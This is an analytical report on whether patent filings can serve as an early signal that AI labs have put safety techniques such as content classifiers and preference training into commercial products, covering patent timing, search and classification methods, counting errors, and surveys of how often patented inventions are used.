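# Patent Filings as an Early Indicator of AI Safety Techniques in Commercial Use

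## What a patent record shows and why economists count patents

A patent indicator is a statistic computed from patent records to measure inventive activity or its direction. Researchers began studying patents this way in the 1930s, and analysts now use patent counts to track individual technologies, including AI. The same records might show when companies start building AI safety techniques into the products they sell.

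Suppose researchers at an AI company publish a paper on a classifier that blocks chatbot requests for help with making a weapon. An analyst at an insurer or a government agency wants to know when the classifier starts running in the company's paid chatbot, before the company announces it, if it ever does. A useful signal would have to arrive around the time of launch at the latest. It would have to be tied to use, because a published technique protects nobody until it is deployed. It would also have to be comparable across firms, so that a record for one company and none for another reflects a difference in their products rather than their disclosure habits.

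An AI safety technique here means a method meant to stop an AI system from causing harm or from acting against the intent of its developers or users, such as the request-blocking classifier. A technique is in commercial use when it runs in a product or service offered to customers, or when the developer used it to train one. Preference training, which adjusts a model using judgments about which of its answers are better, therefore counts as in commercial use when a paid chatbot's model went through it, even though it leaves no separate component in the finished chatbot. A frontier lab is a company, such as Anthropic, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models.

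### From invention to public document

A patent gives an inventor the right to stop others from using an invention for a limited time, in exchange for disclosing how it works. *Patent Statistics as Economic Indicators* (Griliches, 1990) describes the system's stated purpose as rewarding invention with a temporary monopoly and encouraging early disclosure so that others can learn from it. According to the United States patent office (USPTO), the owner may exclude others from making, using or selling the invention, but the patent does not give the owner permission to do these things. A US patent lasts up to 20 years from the first full application and has no force abroad.

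To qualify for a patent, an invention must work, be new and not be an obvious step from what already exists, and the application must explain how to make and use it. Prior art is the earlier public knowledge that can defeat an application, and it can include the inventor's own papers. US law gives inventors a year to file after they first disclose an invention publicly, while in most other countries publication before filing rules out a patent. Nobody can patent an abstract idea, and people were still arguing about whether software counts as one when the OECD (2009), an organisation of mostly rich democracies, published its manual on patent statistics.

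In the United States, a company seeking a patent often begins with a provisional application. According to the USPTO's *Provisional Application for Patent*, this is a cheaper first filing that describes the invention but needs no formal claims. The USPTO does not examine it, and it lapses after 12 months. If the company files a full application within that time, it can keep the provisional's filing date as its priority date, the earliest filing date the application can claim for its invention. If the company lets the provisional lapse instead, the USPTO never publishes it.

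The full application adds the claims and joins the queue for examination. The office normally publishes it about 18 months after the priority date, an interval known as the publication delay. Examination usually comes later. Miller Johnson's *More Visibility Into Patent Timing at the USPTO* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, reports that the first substantive response takes an average of 22 months from filing. The USPTO (2026) counted 776,995 unexamined applications in April.

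Suppose a lab filed a provisional application on 1 March 2025 and the full application exactly a year later. The full application would become public around 1 September 2026. At the current average wait, the examiner would first respond in January 2028, and any grant would come later. The OECD says a grant usually takes two to eight years. An analyst who waited for grants would learn about the classifier long after it mattered, so any early signal has to come from published applications.

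Applications also have the advantage of depending less on the patent office than grants do. Griliches reported that about two in three US applications were eventually granted, compared with more than 90 percent in France until the mid-1970s and 35 percent in Germany. He also concluded that an apparent decline in American invention was largely due to the US patent office's bureaucratic cycle. An unexamined application is weaker evidence that an invention is new, but that hardly matters for tracking commercial use, since a company can run a classifier that an examiner later finds obvious.

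A published application contains far more than a title and a date. These are the fields an analyst reads:

| Field | What it contains | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Priority date | The earliest filing date the application can claim | The closest date on record to the invention itself |
| Assignee | The person or company listed as owner | Tying the filing to a firm, though the name may be a subsidiary's and the invention may come from elsewhere |
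| Inventors | Names and addresses | Matching the filing to a research team and its papers |
| Classification codes | Technical categories, which patent examiners assign | Gathering filings on similar technology |
| Claims | Numbered sentences that define what the patent legally covers | Seeing what the company wants to own |
| Description | How the invention works and how to make and use it | Identifying the technique and its intended setting |
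| Citations | Earlier patents and publications relevant to the invention | Tracing a technique back to the research behind it |

When a company seeks protection for the same or a closely related invention in several countries, the filings make up a patent family. Counting families avoids counting one invention several times.

Two of these fields, the classification codes and the description, are easy to misread. Codes follow technical function, so one subclass can hold inventions with very different uses. Griliches mentions a subclass for dispensing liquids that contains both a water pistol and a holy water dispenser. A classifier that blocks dangerous requests could likewise be grouped with spam filters. The description can cover much more than the claims. If it mentions a safety filter as an optional part of a larger system and the claims omit the filter, the document is weak evidence that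 the company invented a filter, and weaker evidence that it uses one.

### Why economists took patents as data

Economists counted patents because they had almost no other way to measure invention. Before the late 1950s, there were no general statistics on research and development (R&D) spending. Patent records were public and dated, described each invention in detail, and went back to the nineteenth century in most OECD countries. Economists also didn't have to pay for a survey, because applicants had already supplied the information to get their patents.

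The economist Jacob Schmookler first hoped that patent counts would measure the output of invention and so help explain productivity growth. According to Griliches, there was little correlation between patent counts and productivity growth. Schmookler then reinterpreted the counts as an index of inventive activity, which is closer to effort than to results.

Schmookler (1962), in *Changes in Industry and in the State of Knowledge*, followed American railroads for more than a century and found that patents rose and fell with investment. Patents generally turned up or down one to three years after investment did. At the industry's all-time high, railroad share prices peaked in 1908, investment in 1911 and patents in 1912. Some of the lag came from counting patents when they were granted instead of when they were applied for, but even after allowing for this, Schmookler could conclude only that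 invention and investment moved together. Railroad patents were a decent record of where money was already going, which ought to worry anyone who wants an early indicator.

An industry's patent count also depends on whether patents are assigned to the industries that make inventions or to those that use them. Schmookler assigned patents on capital goods (equipment used in production) to the industries that would use them, and found that those industries' investment accounted for 85 to 92 percent of the variation in patent numbers. When patents were assigned to the industries that made the inventions, sales accounted for about 43 percent. Scherer (1982), in *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention*, retested the idea on 15,112 patents from 443 large US corporations. Four students read every patent and judged which industries would use it. Across 245 industries, investment explained about 54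 percent of the variation in capital goods patents, less than Schmookler had found but still substantial. About a third of all the patents had uses too broad to assign to any particular group of industries. AI safety patents are also hard to assign to users, because the company that patents a monitoring method may not be the one whose product runs it.

By 1990 there was enough of this work for Griliches to ask what patent statistics were good for. A simple model in the survey makes the reasoning explicit. Let $K$ be the economically valuable knowledge a firm produces, which nobody can observe, $R$ its research spending and $P$ its patent count. Then

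$$K = R + u, \qquad P = aK + v.$$

Here $u$ covers luck and unmeasured effort in research, $a$ converts knowledge into patents, and $v$ is everything else that affects the patent count. Patents are a good measure of knowledge when $v$ is small. Nobody can check that directly, but substituting the first equation into the second gives $P = aR + au + v$. The error, $au + v$, varies more than $v$ alone, so if patents follow research spending closely, they must follow the unseen knowledge even more closely.

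Griliches reported that differences in R&D spending typically explained about 90 percent of the variation in patents across firms and industries, but about 30 percent within a single firm over time. Patent counts are therefore much better at showing which of two companies invents more than at showing that one company has changed course this year, which is closer to what the analyst with the classifier wants to know.

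The model also assumes that $v$ is random and independent of $u$, so which part of a firm's knowledge gets patented is in effect a matter of chance. This assumption is hard to defend for one technique at one lab, where $v$ includes the lab's policy on whether to file at all, though it may be tolerable for a thousand manufacturers.

Griliches acknowledged that patent counts miss some inventions, because some do not qualify for a patent and the owners of others choose not to seek one. Patents also differ enormously in value, and most are worth very little. Economists usually handle the gaps in coverage by comparing firms within one industry, where they hope the gaps are similar. For the differences in value, they usually rely on large samples, though Griliches doubted that this helped much, given how few patents hold most of the value. Neither method works well for frontier labs, because there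 are only a handful of them and their filing habits differ widely even though they are in the same business. Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate* reports 671 US applications on AI from Google in 2025 and none from xAI.

The survey still judged patents "a unique resource" for studying technical change, and researchers went on to use them. *Appropriating the returns of patent statistics* (Mendonça, Confraria and Godinho, 2021) analysed some 1,800 journal articles that cited the survey between 1990 and 2019. The first known weakness it lists, and the most important one here, is that patents protect inventions, not innovations. An invention is a new method. It becomes an innovation when somebody puts it into a product or a working process, which a patent application does not require.

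### The three links between use and discovery

Suppose a lab has put a safety technique into a product. A patent search will reveal this only if the use has led to a filing, the filing has been published in time, and the search finds it.

Whether a firm files for a patent on a technique it uses depends on its propensity to patent, which is the share of its inventions that it tries to patent. A company that prefers secrecy can use a technique for years without it appearing in the patent record.

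Patent data is less complete for recent filings. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, charted the five companies with the most AI patents. Filings by many leading companies appeared to drop in 2019, the last year of its data, but CSET warned that lags in the data might explain the drop. Anyone looking for a technique that went into use last month is searching entirely within this period of incomplete data.

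A patent search can miss relevant records because names vary. CSET staff had to match "Intel", "Intel Corp" and "Intel Corporation" by hand. Techniques also have variant names, and an application for a safety classifier may refer to content moderation and never include the word "safety". There are also many patents to search. Axios put worldwide AI patent grants in 2025 at 107,279, not counting pending applications.

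A search finds a technique only if all three links hold, so moderate weaknesses multiply. If each link held 70% of the time, given that the one before it had held, a search would find only about a third of the techniques in use ($0.7^3 \approx 0.34$). These numbers are illustrative. For a lab that files almost no patent applications, the first link would hold far less often, and even a perfect search could not make up for that.

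A search that does find a patent still doesn't show that the company uses the technique. Miller (2019) points out in *What Do Patents Mean* that a patent carries no obligation to use the invention, and that a company may file without intending to commercialise it. CSET is slightly more optimistic, treating patents as a possible signal of what a company is interested in bringing to market, while allowing for other motives. But a company's interest in bringing a classifier to market doesn't show that the classifier is running in the chatbot.

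## Finding and counting patents on AI safety techniques

Patent offices don't classify inventions by whether they make AI safer, so anyone counting AI safety patents has to decide which techniques to include, find them among several hundred thousand AI filings a year, and choose whether to count documents, patent families or something else. Each of these steps can change the total severalfold.

### Choosing what to look for

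Particular techniques are easier to search for than "AI safety" as a whole. A reasonable list has six categories, some much easier to find than others: preference training, content classifiers, prompt-injection detection, watermarking, interpretability and privacy protection.

Watermarking means hiding a signal in a model's output so that software can later recognise the output as AI-made. Patent drafters have used the word for decades, and the Cooperative Patent Classification (CPC), which the US and European patent offices share, has codes for watermarks in images and sound. Many of the patents under those codes are about copyright, so the search also has to be limited to patents that involve a generative model.

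Prompt injection is an attack in which text that an AI system reads, such as a web page, contains instructions that hijack the system. The phrase came into use only in 2022 and has few other meanings, so a search for it should return few irrelevant patents. It will miss applications that use "malicious instruction" or "adversarial input" for the same thing. Because the field is young, a large share of the filings may not have been published yet.

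Interpretability research studies how a model arrives at its outputs. The CPC has a code for explainable AI, G06N 5/045, but it covers both a bank's tool for explaining a model's loan rejections to customers and a method for detecting deceptive outputs. Privacy protection has the same problem on a larger scale. Privacy patents are plentiful and easy to find, but the analyst has to decide which of them stop an AI system from leaking personal data and which only encrypt a database.

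Content classifiers developed from spam filters, parental controls and social media moderation, and a patent's claims may not show whether the filter is for a chatbot or a comment section. Preference training is probably the hardest of the six techniques to search for. The obvious search terms bring up patents on recommendation systems, which often mention "user preferences" and "feedback". The same training run can also teach a chatbot both to refuse dangerous requests and to write a better cover letter, so a patent application for the technique may never mention harm.

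### Codes and keywords

Patent examiners assign Cooperative Patent Classification (CPC) codes, so a search by code doesn't depend on the applicant's choice of words. But the CPC has no code for alignment, in the sense of making an AI system act as its developers or users intend. *AI Patents in the United States and China* (Fang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) notes that even AI as a whole has no official classification at either country's patent office. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) found no proper class for generative AI when it prepared its *Patent Landscape Report* in 2024. The most relevant code covered encoder-decoder networks, a general type of neural network, and most of the sub-groups around it were new in 2023.

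Codes are still useful for narrowing a search to AI. *Inventing AI* (2026), an annual count by the patent data company IFI CLAIMS, reports that most of the top AI applicants file mainly under G06N 3, "computing arrangements based on biological models", which includes neural networks. This code can narrow a search to neural networks, but it doesn't single out safety techniques. Codes also change over time. Pairolero, Giczy and colleagues (2025) could not simply rerun the original searches when they extended the USPTO's list of AI patents in *The artificial intelligence patent dataset (AIPD) 2023 update*, because the classification authorities had replaced many of the codes.

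Keywords can be as specific as the analyst likes, but patents also use AI safety terms in other senses. "Alignment" can refer to wheels, lenses, optical fibres or the masks used to print microchips, and "safety" to seat belts, brakes and machine guards. Restricting the search to AI patents only partly solves this problem, because self-driving cars and factory robots use AI and their patents are often about safety in the ordinary sense. In AI, "alignment" also commonly means matching words across two languages or a caption to its image.

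Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia (2024) faced this problem in *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development* when choosing keywords to find research papers on responsible AI. They began with 31 keywords from the AI risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency, and kept only 12, dropping words such as "robustness", "validation" and "accuracy", which AI researchers use about almost everything. They then added 15 terms on sustainability and governance and removed two that brought in irrelevant papers.

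A workable query for safety patents has to combine words for the system with words for the danger. For example:

```
("language model" OR "generative model")
AND (harmful OR unsafe OR jailbreak) NEAR (prompt OR response OR output)
```

A query's results depend on which parts of the patent document it covers. WIPO searched titles, abstracts and claims for most types of generative model, and added descriptions for large language models. Searching descriptions finds safety filters that a company describes without claiming, but it also finds any application with a stock sentence about filtering harmful output. It therefore makes sense to search the claims first and keep the extra hits from descriptions separate.

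The terms that applicants use also change over time. WIPO's *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026) counted 881 patent families on large language models in 2023 and more than 14,100 in 2025, while families on "autoregressive models" rose only from 126 to 557. Large language models are autoregressive (they produce text one piece at a time, each depending on what came before), and WIPO suspects that applicants have switched terms. Families on speech and music fell in 2024 even though companies were launching voice products, possibly because newer voice systems run on general language models, so their patents are counted under text. The count for a safety technique could fall in the same way even as more companies used it.

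Keyword and code searches tend to miss many patents. Pairolero and colleagues compare their dataset with CSET's, which relies on such searches. CSET's method found about 75,000 AI applications and patents published worldwide in 2020, while the USPTO's original model, with its cut-off set to give a realistic total, found nearly 150,000 in the United States alone. Part of the gap comes from different definitions of AI, but they also expect narrow queries to undercount.

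One way around the vocabulary problem is to search groups of related patents. ETO's *Map of Patents*, an online tool, sorts hundreds of millions of patent documents into more than 116,000 clusters, using citations, similar text and the classification codes that examiners assign. An analyst who knows of one patent on a request-blocking classifier can look through its cluster for similar patents that use different words.

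### Training a classifier to find AI patents

For the USPTO's AI Patent Dataset, researchers instead train a machine-learning model on examples of patents that are and aren't about AI, then use it to score every other patent. Because the USPTO has published so much about the dataset's errors, the dataset is the best guide to what could go wrong in a similar project on AI safety patents.

The original version, from 2021, started with "seed" patents that were very likely to be about AI, keeping only documents returned by queries in all four of the classification systems it used. It then followed citations, family links and shared codes from the seeds, and drew its negative examples from the documents this search didn't reach. These negatives were reliable but easy to classify, because the method excluded borderline documents. It trained a separate model to tell the two groups apart for each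 of eight branches of AI, such as vision, speech and machine learning, none of which is about safety.

On 368 documents from outside the training examples, 40.5 percent of the patents the original model flagged were about AI (its precision). The model flagged 37.5 percent of the patents that were about AI (its recall).

The 2023 update covers 15.4 million US patents and published applications and uses a language model trained on patent text. Its builders also used a simpler model to find hard cases, which were documents it scored near 50 percent, and graduate students in AI labelled 1,147 of them. The new and old models disagreed on 55 percent of the 2.63 million documents that at least one of them classified as AI. In about 42 percent of the disagreements in machine learning, one model scored the document at 90 percent or higher for AI and the other at 10 percent or lower, so a high score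 from one model is evidently not reliable by itself.

Reviewers read a sample of the disputed documents and found that the new model was right more often. Its overall precision was 68 percent and its recall was 79 percent, though these figures are based on only 30 documents. In a further check of 300 documents that only the new model had flagged, precision was 39 percent. It ranged from 20 to 59 percent across reviewers, even though each read a random 100 of the same 300. Many patents describe software that receives data and acts on it, and people disagree about when such software counts as AI. They would probably disagree at least as much about when a content filter counts as a safety technique.

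WIPO's count of generative AI patents used a similar method but chose its negative examples differently. WIPO first collected candidates through keyword and patent classification code searches, plus about a hundred prompts to a commercial AI search tool. It then trained a classifier to remove irrelevant results, using AI patents closely related to generative AI as negative examples. In a sample test, the classifier had a precision of 80 percent and a recall of 90 percent. This design is better for safety patents because a classifier can easily exclude unrelated inventions, such as gearboxes, but has more difficulty distinguishing a chatbot's safety filter from a spam filter.

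Fang and colleagues report much higher scores for their own classifier of AI patents, and contrast its 97 percent precision with the USPTO's 40.5 percent. The two numbers come from different kinds of test:

| Who or what did the classifying | Tested on | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| USPTO dataset, original (Pairolero and colleagues) | 368 documents from outside the training examples | 40.5% | 37.5% |
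| USPTO patent examiners (Pairolero and colleagues) | A random sample from outside the training examples | 34.8% | 81.6% |
| USPTO dataset, 2023 update (Pairolero and colleagues) | 30 documents on which the old and new models disagreed | 68.2% | 79.0% |
| Generative AI classifier (WIPO) | A sample of unstated size | 80% | 90% |
| AI patent classifier (Fang and colleagues) | A held-out fifth of the USPTO's seeds and easy negatives | 97.0% | 91.3% |

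Fang and colleagues' test leaves out most of the hard cases. When the USPTO team tested its updated machine-learning model on held-out training data, precision was 83 percent and recall 94 percent, so much of the apparent gap comes from the choice of test. Fang and colleagues also blame the original model's poor results on errors in the USPTO's labelled examples, yet they train their own classifier on the same examples. Their stronger evidence is that patents flagged only by their classifier have closer citation links to undisputed AI patents than patents flagged only by the USPTO's model. Wu, Min and colleagues, in *Data and methods for identifying artificial intelligence-related patents*, also found substantial limits in the widely used methods, and concentrated on cleaning the labels before training.

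Scores for simpler methods are lower still. *A Global Dataset Mapping the AI Innovation* (2025), which reports an accuracy of about 98 percent for its own AI patent classifier, cites an F1 score of 0.59 for keyword searching. (F1 combines precision and recall, and is 1 for a perfect search.)

An analyst could also ask a large language model to read each patent and decide whether it covers a safety technique. The appeal is that a written definition can replace thousands of labelled examples. The evidence so far is mixed. *Large Language Models, Encoder Architectures and Hybrid Approaches for Patent Classification* (2026) compared language models with smaller, specially trained models at assigning CPC codes. The two kinds had complementary strengths, and sending the language model the patents that the smaller model was least sure of improved the results for those patents. Errors were worst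 in broad categories that cut across technologies, as AI safety does.

Automatic labels were less accurate in Tyche Institute's *Patent Topology*, a small project on patents for trustworthy AI. The project found them right 17 percent of the time on a strict reading and 32 percent on a lenient one, and decided to have people review its clusters.

### Counting something rare

Fang and colleagues counted about a fifth of the US patents granted in 2023 as AI patents. AI safety patents surely make up a far smaller share of AI patents, and any given error rate distorts the count more when the patents are rarer.

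Suppose an analyst has 100,000 AI patents, of which 500, or 0.5 percent, concern safety. A classifier with a sensitivity (recall) of 80 percent flags 400 of the 500. Even if its specificity, the share of irrelevant patents it correctly leaves unflagged, is 99 percent, it also flags 1 percent of the other 99,500 patents, or 995. Only 29 percent of the 1,395 flagged patents are about safety, so an analyst who published the raw count would overstate the number of safety patents almost threefold.

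If the error rates are known, the total can be corrected. Let $p$ be the true share of safety patents, $q$ the share the classifier flags, $s$ its sensitivity and $c$ its specificity. The flagged patents are the safety patents it catches plus the others it flags by mistake:

$$q = sp + (1-c)(1-p)$$

Solving for the true share gives

$$p = \frac{q + c - 1}{s + c - 1}.$$

In the example, $q$ is 0.01395, so $p = 0.00395/0.79 = 0.005$, or 500 patents, as it should be.

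The correction is very sensitive to $c$. The formula would give about 250 safety patents if specificity were 98.8 percent, and about 750 if it were 99.2 percent. An analyst would have to read roughly 10,000 irrelevant patents to estimate specificity to within about 0.2 percentage points. It is much less work to read all 1,395 flagged patents and remove the false positives. The only false positives left would then be the reader's own mistakes.

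The 100 safety patents that the classifier missed are harder to deal with because they are scattered among 98,605 unflagged patents. A random sample of 1,000 would turn up about one. A better check is to collect safety patents already known from other sources, such as company announcements or papers by the same inventors, and see how many the classifier flags. This gives a rough estimate of sensitivity, though known patents are probably easier to find than unknown ones.

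Pairolero and colleagues give a related formula that uses precision instead of specificity. The true number of AI patents times recall equals the number flagged times precision, because both products are the number of correctly flagged patents. If precision and recall are equal, the wrongly flagged patents offset the missed ones, and the number flagged equals the true number. With the original USPTO model's scores, the total would be only about 7 percent too low, even though most of the flagged patents were not AI patents. For WIPO's generative AI count, the same arithmetic suggests a total about 12 percent too high.

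A list like the USPTO's is accurate enough for an economist studying national trends, because its errors cancel out in a large total, but not for someone checking whether a particular company has applied for a patent on a particular classifier.

### What published counts of safety patents have found

Researchers have published a few counts of patents on trustworthy, explainable or responsible AI. They disagree wildly.

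PatSnap's *Explainable AI Patent Landscape 2026* (2026), from a company that sells patent search tools, counts 5,644 patent families on explainable AI. India is the leading place to file, and universities are among the top applicants. *A Systematic Literature Review of Human-Centered, Ethical, and Responsible AI* (2023) covers a much wider subject but found only 28 patents, 13 of them on explainability. Three years of growth can't explain why PatSnap's explainability count is more than 400 times larger. The review searched for patents that belonged with a specific body of research, while PatSnap was mapping an industry.

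The mix of topics varies just as much from one count to another. *Explainable AI the Latest Advancements and New Trends* (2025) cites figures from a Chinese research academy that put privacy protection at 63 percent of patents in April 2022, interpretability at 10 percent and fairness at 6 percent. (The survey describes these as shares of all AI patents, but they only make sense as shares of patents on trustworthy AI.) In the literature review, explainability accounts for 46 percent of the patents, fairness for 39 percent and privacy for 14 percent, with some patents in more than one group. Depending on how broadly an analyst defines privacy, it can account for most safety patents or very few of them.

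Septiandri and colleagues started from research papers instead. They identified 1,747 papers on responsible AI from 2015 to 2022 and checked which ones US patents had cited. Patents had cited 97 of them, and the share ranged from 2.8 percent of papers on accountability to 7.8 percent of those on sustainability. This method avoids having to guess which terms applicants use, and a version for safety could start from the main papers on preference training or prompt injection. However, they couldn't determine why a patent cited a paper. The invention might build on a fairness method, or the patent might cite the paper only as background.

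These counts show that companies and universities file patents on related subjects, but none gives a figure for preference training or prompt-injection detection, so they are not much use as a baseline for the techniques that matter most in a chatbot.

### Documents, families or inventions

Even a perfect search can return the same invention more than once, so researchers have to decide what to count. The USPTO's dataset lists an invention's published application and its granted patent separately, and some databases also contain duplicate records. Tyche Institute began with 647,410 candidate rows and had 151,890 records after removing duplicates.

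Most analysts therefore count families, of which there are several kinds. WIPO uses "simple" families, whose members all have the same priority date or dates and essentially the same technical content. Extended families need only some filings in common, so they can group related inventions together. NCSES's *Utility patents granted in artificial intelligence, machine learning, autonomy, and related advances*, an official US statistic, uses families from an international database and counts only those with a granted patent. A family also doesn't always correspond to one invention, because a company can describe one moderation system in a single application or split it into five that each claim a different component.

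Yearly patent counts also depend on which date is used. WIPO assigns a patent family to the year of its first publication, NCSES uses the year of its first grant, and CSET's company tracker uses the year of application. The same filing could therefore appear under 2023 in one chart and 2025 in another.

The definition of AI has a large effect on totals. IFI CLAIMS's *AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone* (2026), the source of Axios's figure for worldwide AI patent grants in 2025, also reports 209,518 AI applications for that year, 23 percent of them on generative AI. WIPO, which drew on IFI CLAIMS data, counted more than 435,000 AI patent families published in 2025, 8.7 percent of them on generative AI. Counting families should give a smaller number than counting applications, so the two organizations must be using very different definitions of AI. Their figures for generative AI alone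 are much closer, at roughly 48,000 applications and 37,808 families.

The choice of country also affects the count. Of the 54,358 generative AI patent families that WIPO found for 2014 to 2023, more than 40,000 included a filing in China and about 10,700 included one in the United States. A search limited to US records would have covered about a fifth of the families. That may be acceptable for an analyst interested only in American companies, but not for one making claims about worldwide patenting.

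One common way to filter out minor inventions is to count only international families, those published in at least two jurisdictions, on the theory that applicants pay for foreign filings when they expect to make money from the invention. In WIPO's figures for generative AI, all families grew 2.7-fold from 2023 to 2025, from about 14,000 to 37,808, while international families grew 1.7-fold, from 1,931 to 3,297. Only about 9 percent of the 2025 families were international, partly because Chinese applicants mostly file at home and partly because many applicants file abroad later. This delay is a serious drawback for an early indicator, because the filter removes recent filings whose applicants have not yet filed abroad.

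A single company can also move the total. WIPO's count of generative AI patent families doubled between 2024 and 2025, from 18,862 to 37,808. Nearly 3,000 of the 2025 families belonged to SoftBank, the Japanese telecoms and investment group, which had almost no generative AI patents before then and filed virtually all of these in 2023. Without SoftBank, the worldwide total would have grown by about 85 percent instead of 100. Japan's count went from 398 families in 2023 to 3,835 in 2025, and without SoftBank it would have reached only about 860.

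WIPO connects the surge with SoftBank's broad move into AI, including heavy spending on data centres and its own language model. That may be right, but SoftBank didn't go from almost no inventions to thousands in a year, and a decision to start filing on everything would look the same in the data as a burst of new ideas. A similar campaign by one company on AI safety would produce six times as many patent families as the entire safety category in the example above.

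To learn when a technique enters use, it makes more sense to record the first patent family each company files on it, with the priority and publication dates, than to count families. A company that files many families on one technique then counts only once for it, and each entry is short enough for someone to read and check.

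## How often a patented invention is put to commercial use

In surveys, inventors report that between half and two-thirds of their patents have been put to commercial use. So if a lab patents a request-blocking classifier, the chance that the classifier ends up in a product is perhaps a little better than even. An analyst can improve on that guess by looking more closely at the patent and the product. But the surveys mostly cover machinery, chemicals and electronics, and the inventors filed their patents more than twenty years ago.

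### What inventors report

*Inventors and invention processes in Europe* (Giuri, Mariani and colleagues, 2007) reports the results of PatVal, a survey of European inventors. The survey went to the inventors of 27,531 patents from six countries, nearly all with priority dates from 1993 to 1997. About a third replied, providing answers on 9,017 patents. At least six years had passed since the applications, so most owners had had time to decide what to do with the inventions.

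The researchers asked whether the owner used the invention in a product or production process, whether it had licensed the patent, and why it had applied for the patent. An unused patent counts as "blocking" if the owner applied for it to stop competitors, and as "sleeping" otherwise.

| What the owner did with the patent | All owners | Large companies | Small companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the invention itself | 50.5% | 50.0% | 55.8% |
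| Licensed it to someone else | 6.4% | 3.0% | 15.0% |
| Used it and licensed it | 4.0% | 3.2% | 6.9% |
| Exchanged licences with another patent owner | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.9% |
| Left it unused, to block competitors | 18.7% | 21.7% | 9.6% |
| Left it sleeping | 17.4% | 19.1% | 8.8% |

If every kind of licence counts as use, 64 percent of the patents were in use. A licence doesn't prove that the licensee ever sold anything, so the 54.5 percent that owners used themselves is a stricter figure.

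Large companies (more than 250 employees) left about 40 percent of their patents unused, against 18 percent for companies with fewer than 100 employees. Giuri and colleagues think this is partly because large companies have their own patent departments, so an extra application costs them little and they file on minor inventions too. So a patent from Google is probably weaker evidence of use than one from a start-up.

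In *Win, lose or draw?*, Walsh, Lee and Jung (2016) asked American inventors what had become of their patents and, if the patents were unused, why. They sampled "triadic" patents, which had been granted in the United States and applied for in Europe and Japan, with priority dates from 2000 to 2003. Of 1,618 patents from firms, 55 percent were in commercial use four to seven years after the application. Commercial use could mean a product, a manufacturing process, a licence or a new company.

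Blocking was a less common reason for non-use than the PatVal figures suggest. Inventors could give more than one reason. For 48 percent of the unused patents, the firm was still exploring the commercial possibilities, and for 30 percent, a change in technology or the market had made the invention less valuable. About 38 percent of the unused patents, or 17 percent of all patents in the sample, served at least partly to block other firms or to stop them from inventing around a different patent. Only 3 percent of all patents were unused purely for that purpose.

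A firm's reason for applying for a patent is little help in predicting whether the firm will use it. Firms used 60 percent of the patents for which the inventor rated commercial exploitation or licensing as a very important motive. They used 59 percent of those for which blocking or defence was very important, and most of these also had a strong commercial motive. So an analyst who finds that a lab files defensively can't conclude that its patents are idle.

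Other surveys give similar rates. *Used, Blocking and Sleeping Patents* (Torrisi, Gambardella and colleagues, 2016) uses a second round of PatVal, which surveyed inventors named in European applications with priority dates from 2003 to 2005. Walsh and colleagues put that survey's rate of commercial use at 58 percent, or 61 percent for the American inventors. They also mention an internal audit of more than 9,000 AT&T patents from the 1930s, almost half of which had reached commercial use.

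### Matching patents to products

Surveys of inventors take years, and inventors can be wrong about what their employer sells. Several groups of economists have instead tried to link patents directly to products, and they generally find less commercial use than the surveys do.

Harford, He and Qiu (2026), in *The Value of Corporate Patent Utilization*, compared the text of US public companies' patents with 125,329 announcements of new products from 2002 to 2022. They represented the meaning of each document as a list of numbers, then scored how similar each new product was to the patents its maker had applied for in the previous five years. They counted a patent as used if its similarity to a new product scored in the top fifth of all scores. By this measure, a company's new products in a given year used an average of 31.3 percent of its recent patents.

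That percentage depends heavily on the cut-off Harford and colleagues chose. They also left out patents on production processes, which would probably include methods for training AI models. Their measure may miss patents that are in use. Of Apple's patents, one on a "multi-functional hand-held device" was the closest match to the announcement of the iPhone 4, and one on how a chip handles acknowledgements of written data was the most distant. But Apple would be unlikely to mention that chip function in an announcement even if the phone relied on it. A safety monitor that runs out of customers' sight would probably match just as poorly.

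EPFL's *Novel method to track the commercialization of inventions* (2025) describes another approach, searching the web for traces of products associated with a patent. The researchers tried it on 3,070 patents from a US defence programme for small businesses. They found signs of commercialisation for 21.5 percent, according to the abstract in New Economics Papers (2025), a digest of working papers. That figure is best treated as a minimum, since a company can sell a product, especially to the military, without leaving much trace online.

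In *Patents to Products*, Argente, Baslandze and colleagues (2023) started from the products instead, using shop-scanner data on consumer goods from about 35,000 firms between 2006 and 2015. They used text similarity to assign each firm's patents to product categories such as batteries or yogurt. Firms that had never applied for a patent introduced more than 54 percent of new products. Giving more weight to products that improved more on what was already on sale raised their share to 65 percent. Fontana and colleagues (2013) complain that researchers acknowledge that patents miss innovations like these, then rely on patents anyway because the data are so rich and easy to get.

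Among firms that patented, 10 percent more filings were associated with only 0.4 percent more new products the following year. The link was weaker for larger firms, which Argente and colleagues also report in the 2025 version of the paper. To explain this pattern, they built an economic model of firms that can patent an idea without selling it. In the 2023 version, they estimate that 61.6 percent of an average firm's filings, and 83.5 percent of the largest firms' filings, deter competitors without leading to a product.

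Those estimates are hard to reconcile with the 3 to 17 percent that Walsh and colleagues found. This may be partly because a firm in the model decides once, when it has the idea, whether to patent it and whether to sell it. The model therefore leaves out firms that meant to sell an invention and failed, as many of the surveyed inventors described. A patented invention can also improve an existing product without leading to a new one. The inventors' answers seem the better guide for judging an individual patent.

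The most direct evidence comes from companies that list which patents cover which products. In the United States, a company that marks its product as patented can recover damages for infringement that took place before it sued. Since 2011, it has been able to mark a product with the address of a web page that lists the patents, which is known as virtual patent marking. The change also made marking available to companies that distribute software online.

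Few patent owners publish marking pages, which are web pages that list the patents covering each product. De Rassenfosse (2018), in *Notice failure revisited*, searched for marking pages from 200 randomly chosen owners of active US patents and found them for about 12 percent. Among owners that sell products, the share may be about 25 percent. Some companies aren't sure which of their patents cover which products, and others don't want to show competitors which patents matter. Wrongly marking a product can also lead to a lawsuit.

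De Rassenfosse's *Insights from Product-Patent Correspondence* describes a database of products and patents built from these marking pages. The median product has three patents, and a tenth of products have ten or more. If a lab's marking page listed a safety patent next to its chatbot, that would be nearly conclusive evidence that the technique was in use. The lack of a page would be very weak evidence that it wasn't, because most patent owners don't have one.

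### Which safety techniques a company would patent

Companies are more likely to patent an invention if they can exploit it commercially. Applying costs money and discloses the method, so it is most worthwhile when customers will pay for the invention and the owner can tell whether a rival is copying it.

A filter that a lab sells to other businesses for screening their chatbots' answers meets both conditions. Customers compare it with competing filters, and the lab can buy a competitor's version and study how it behaves. If the lab files any safety patents, it will probably file one on this filter.

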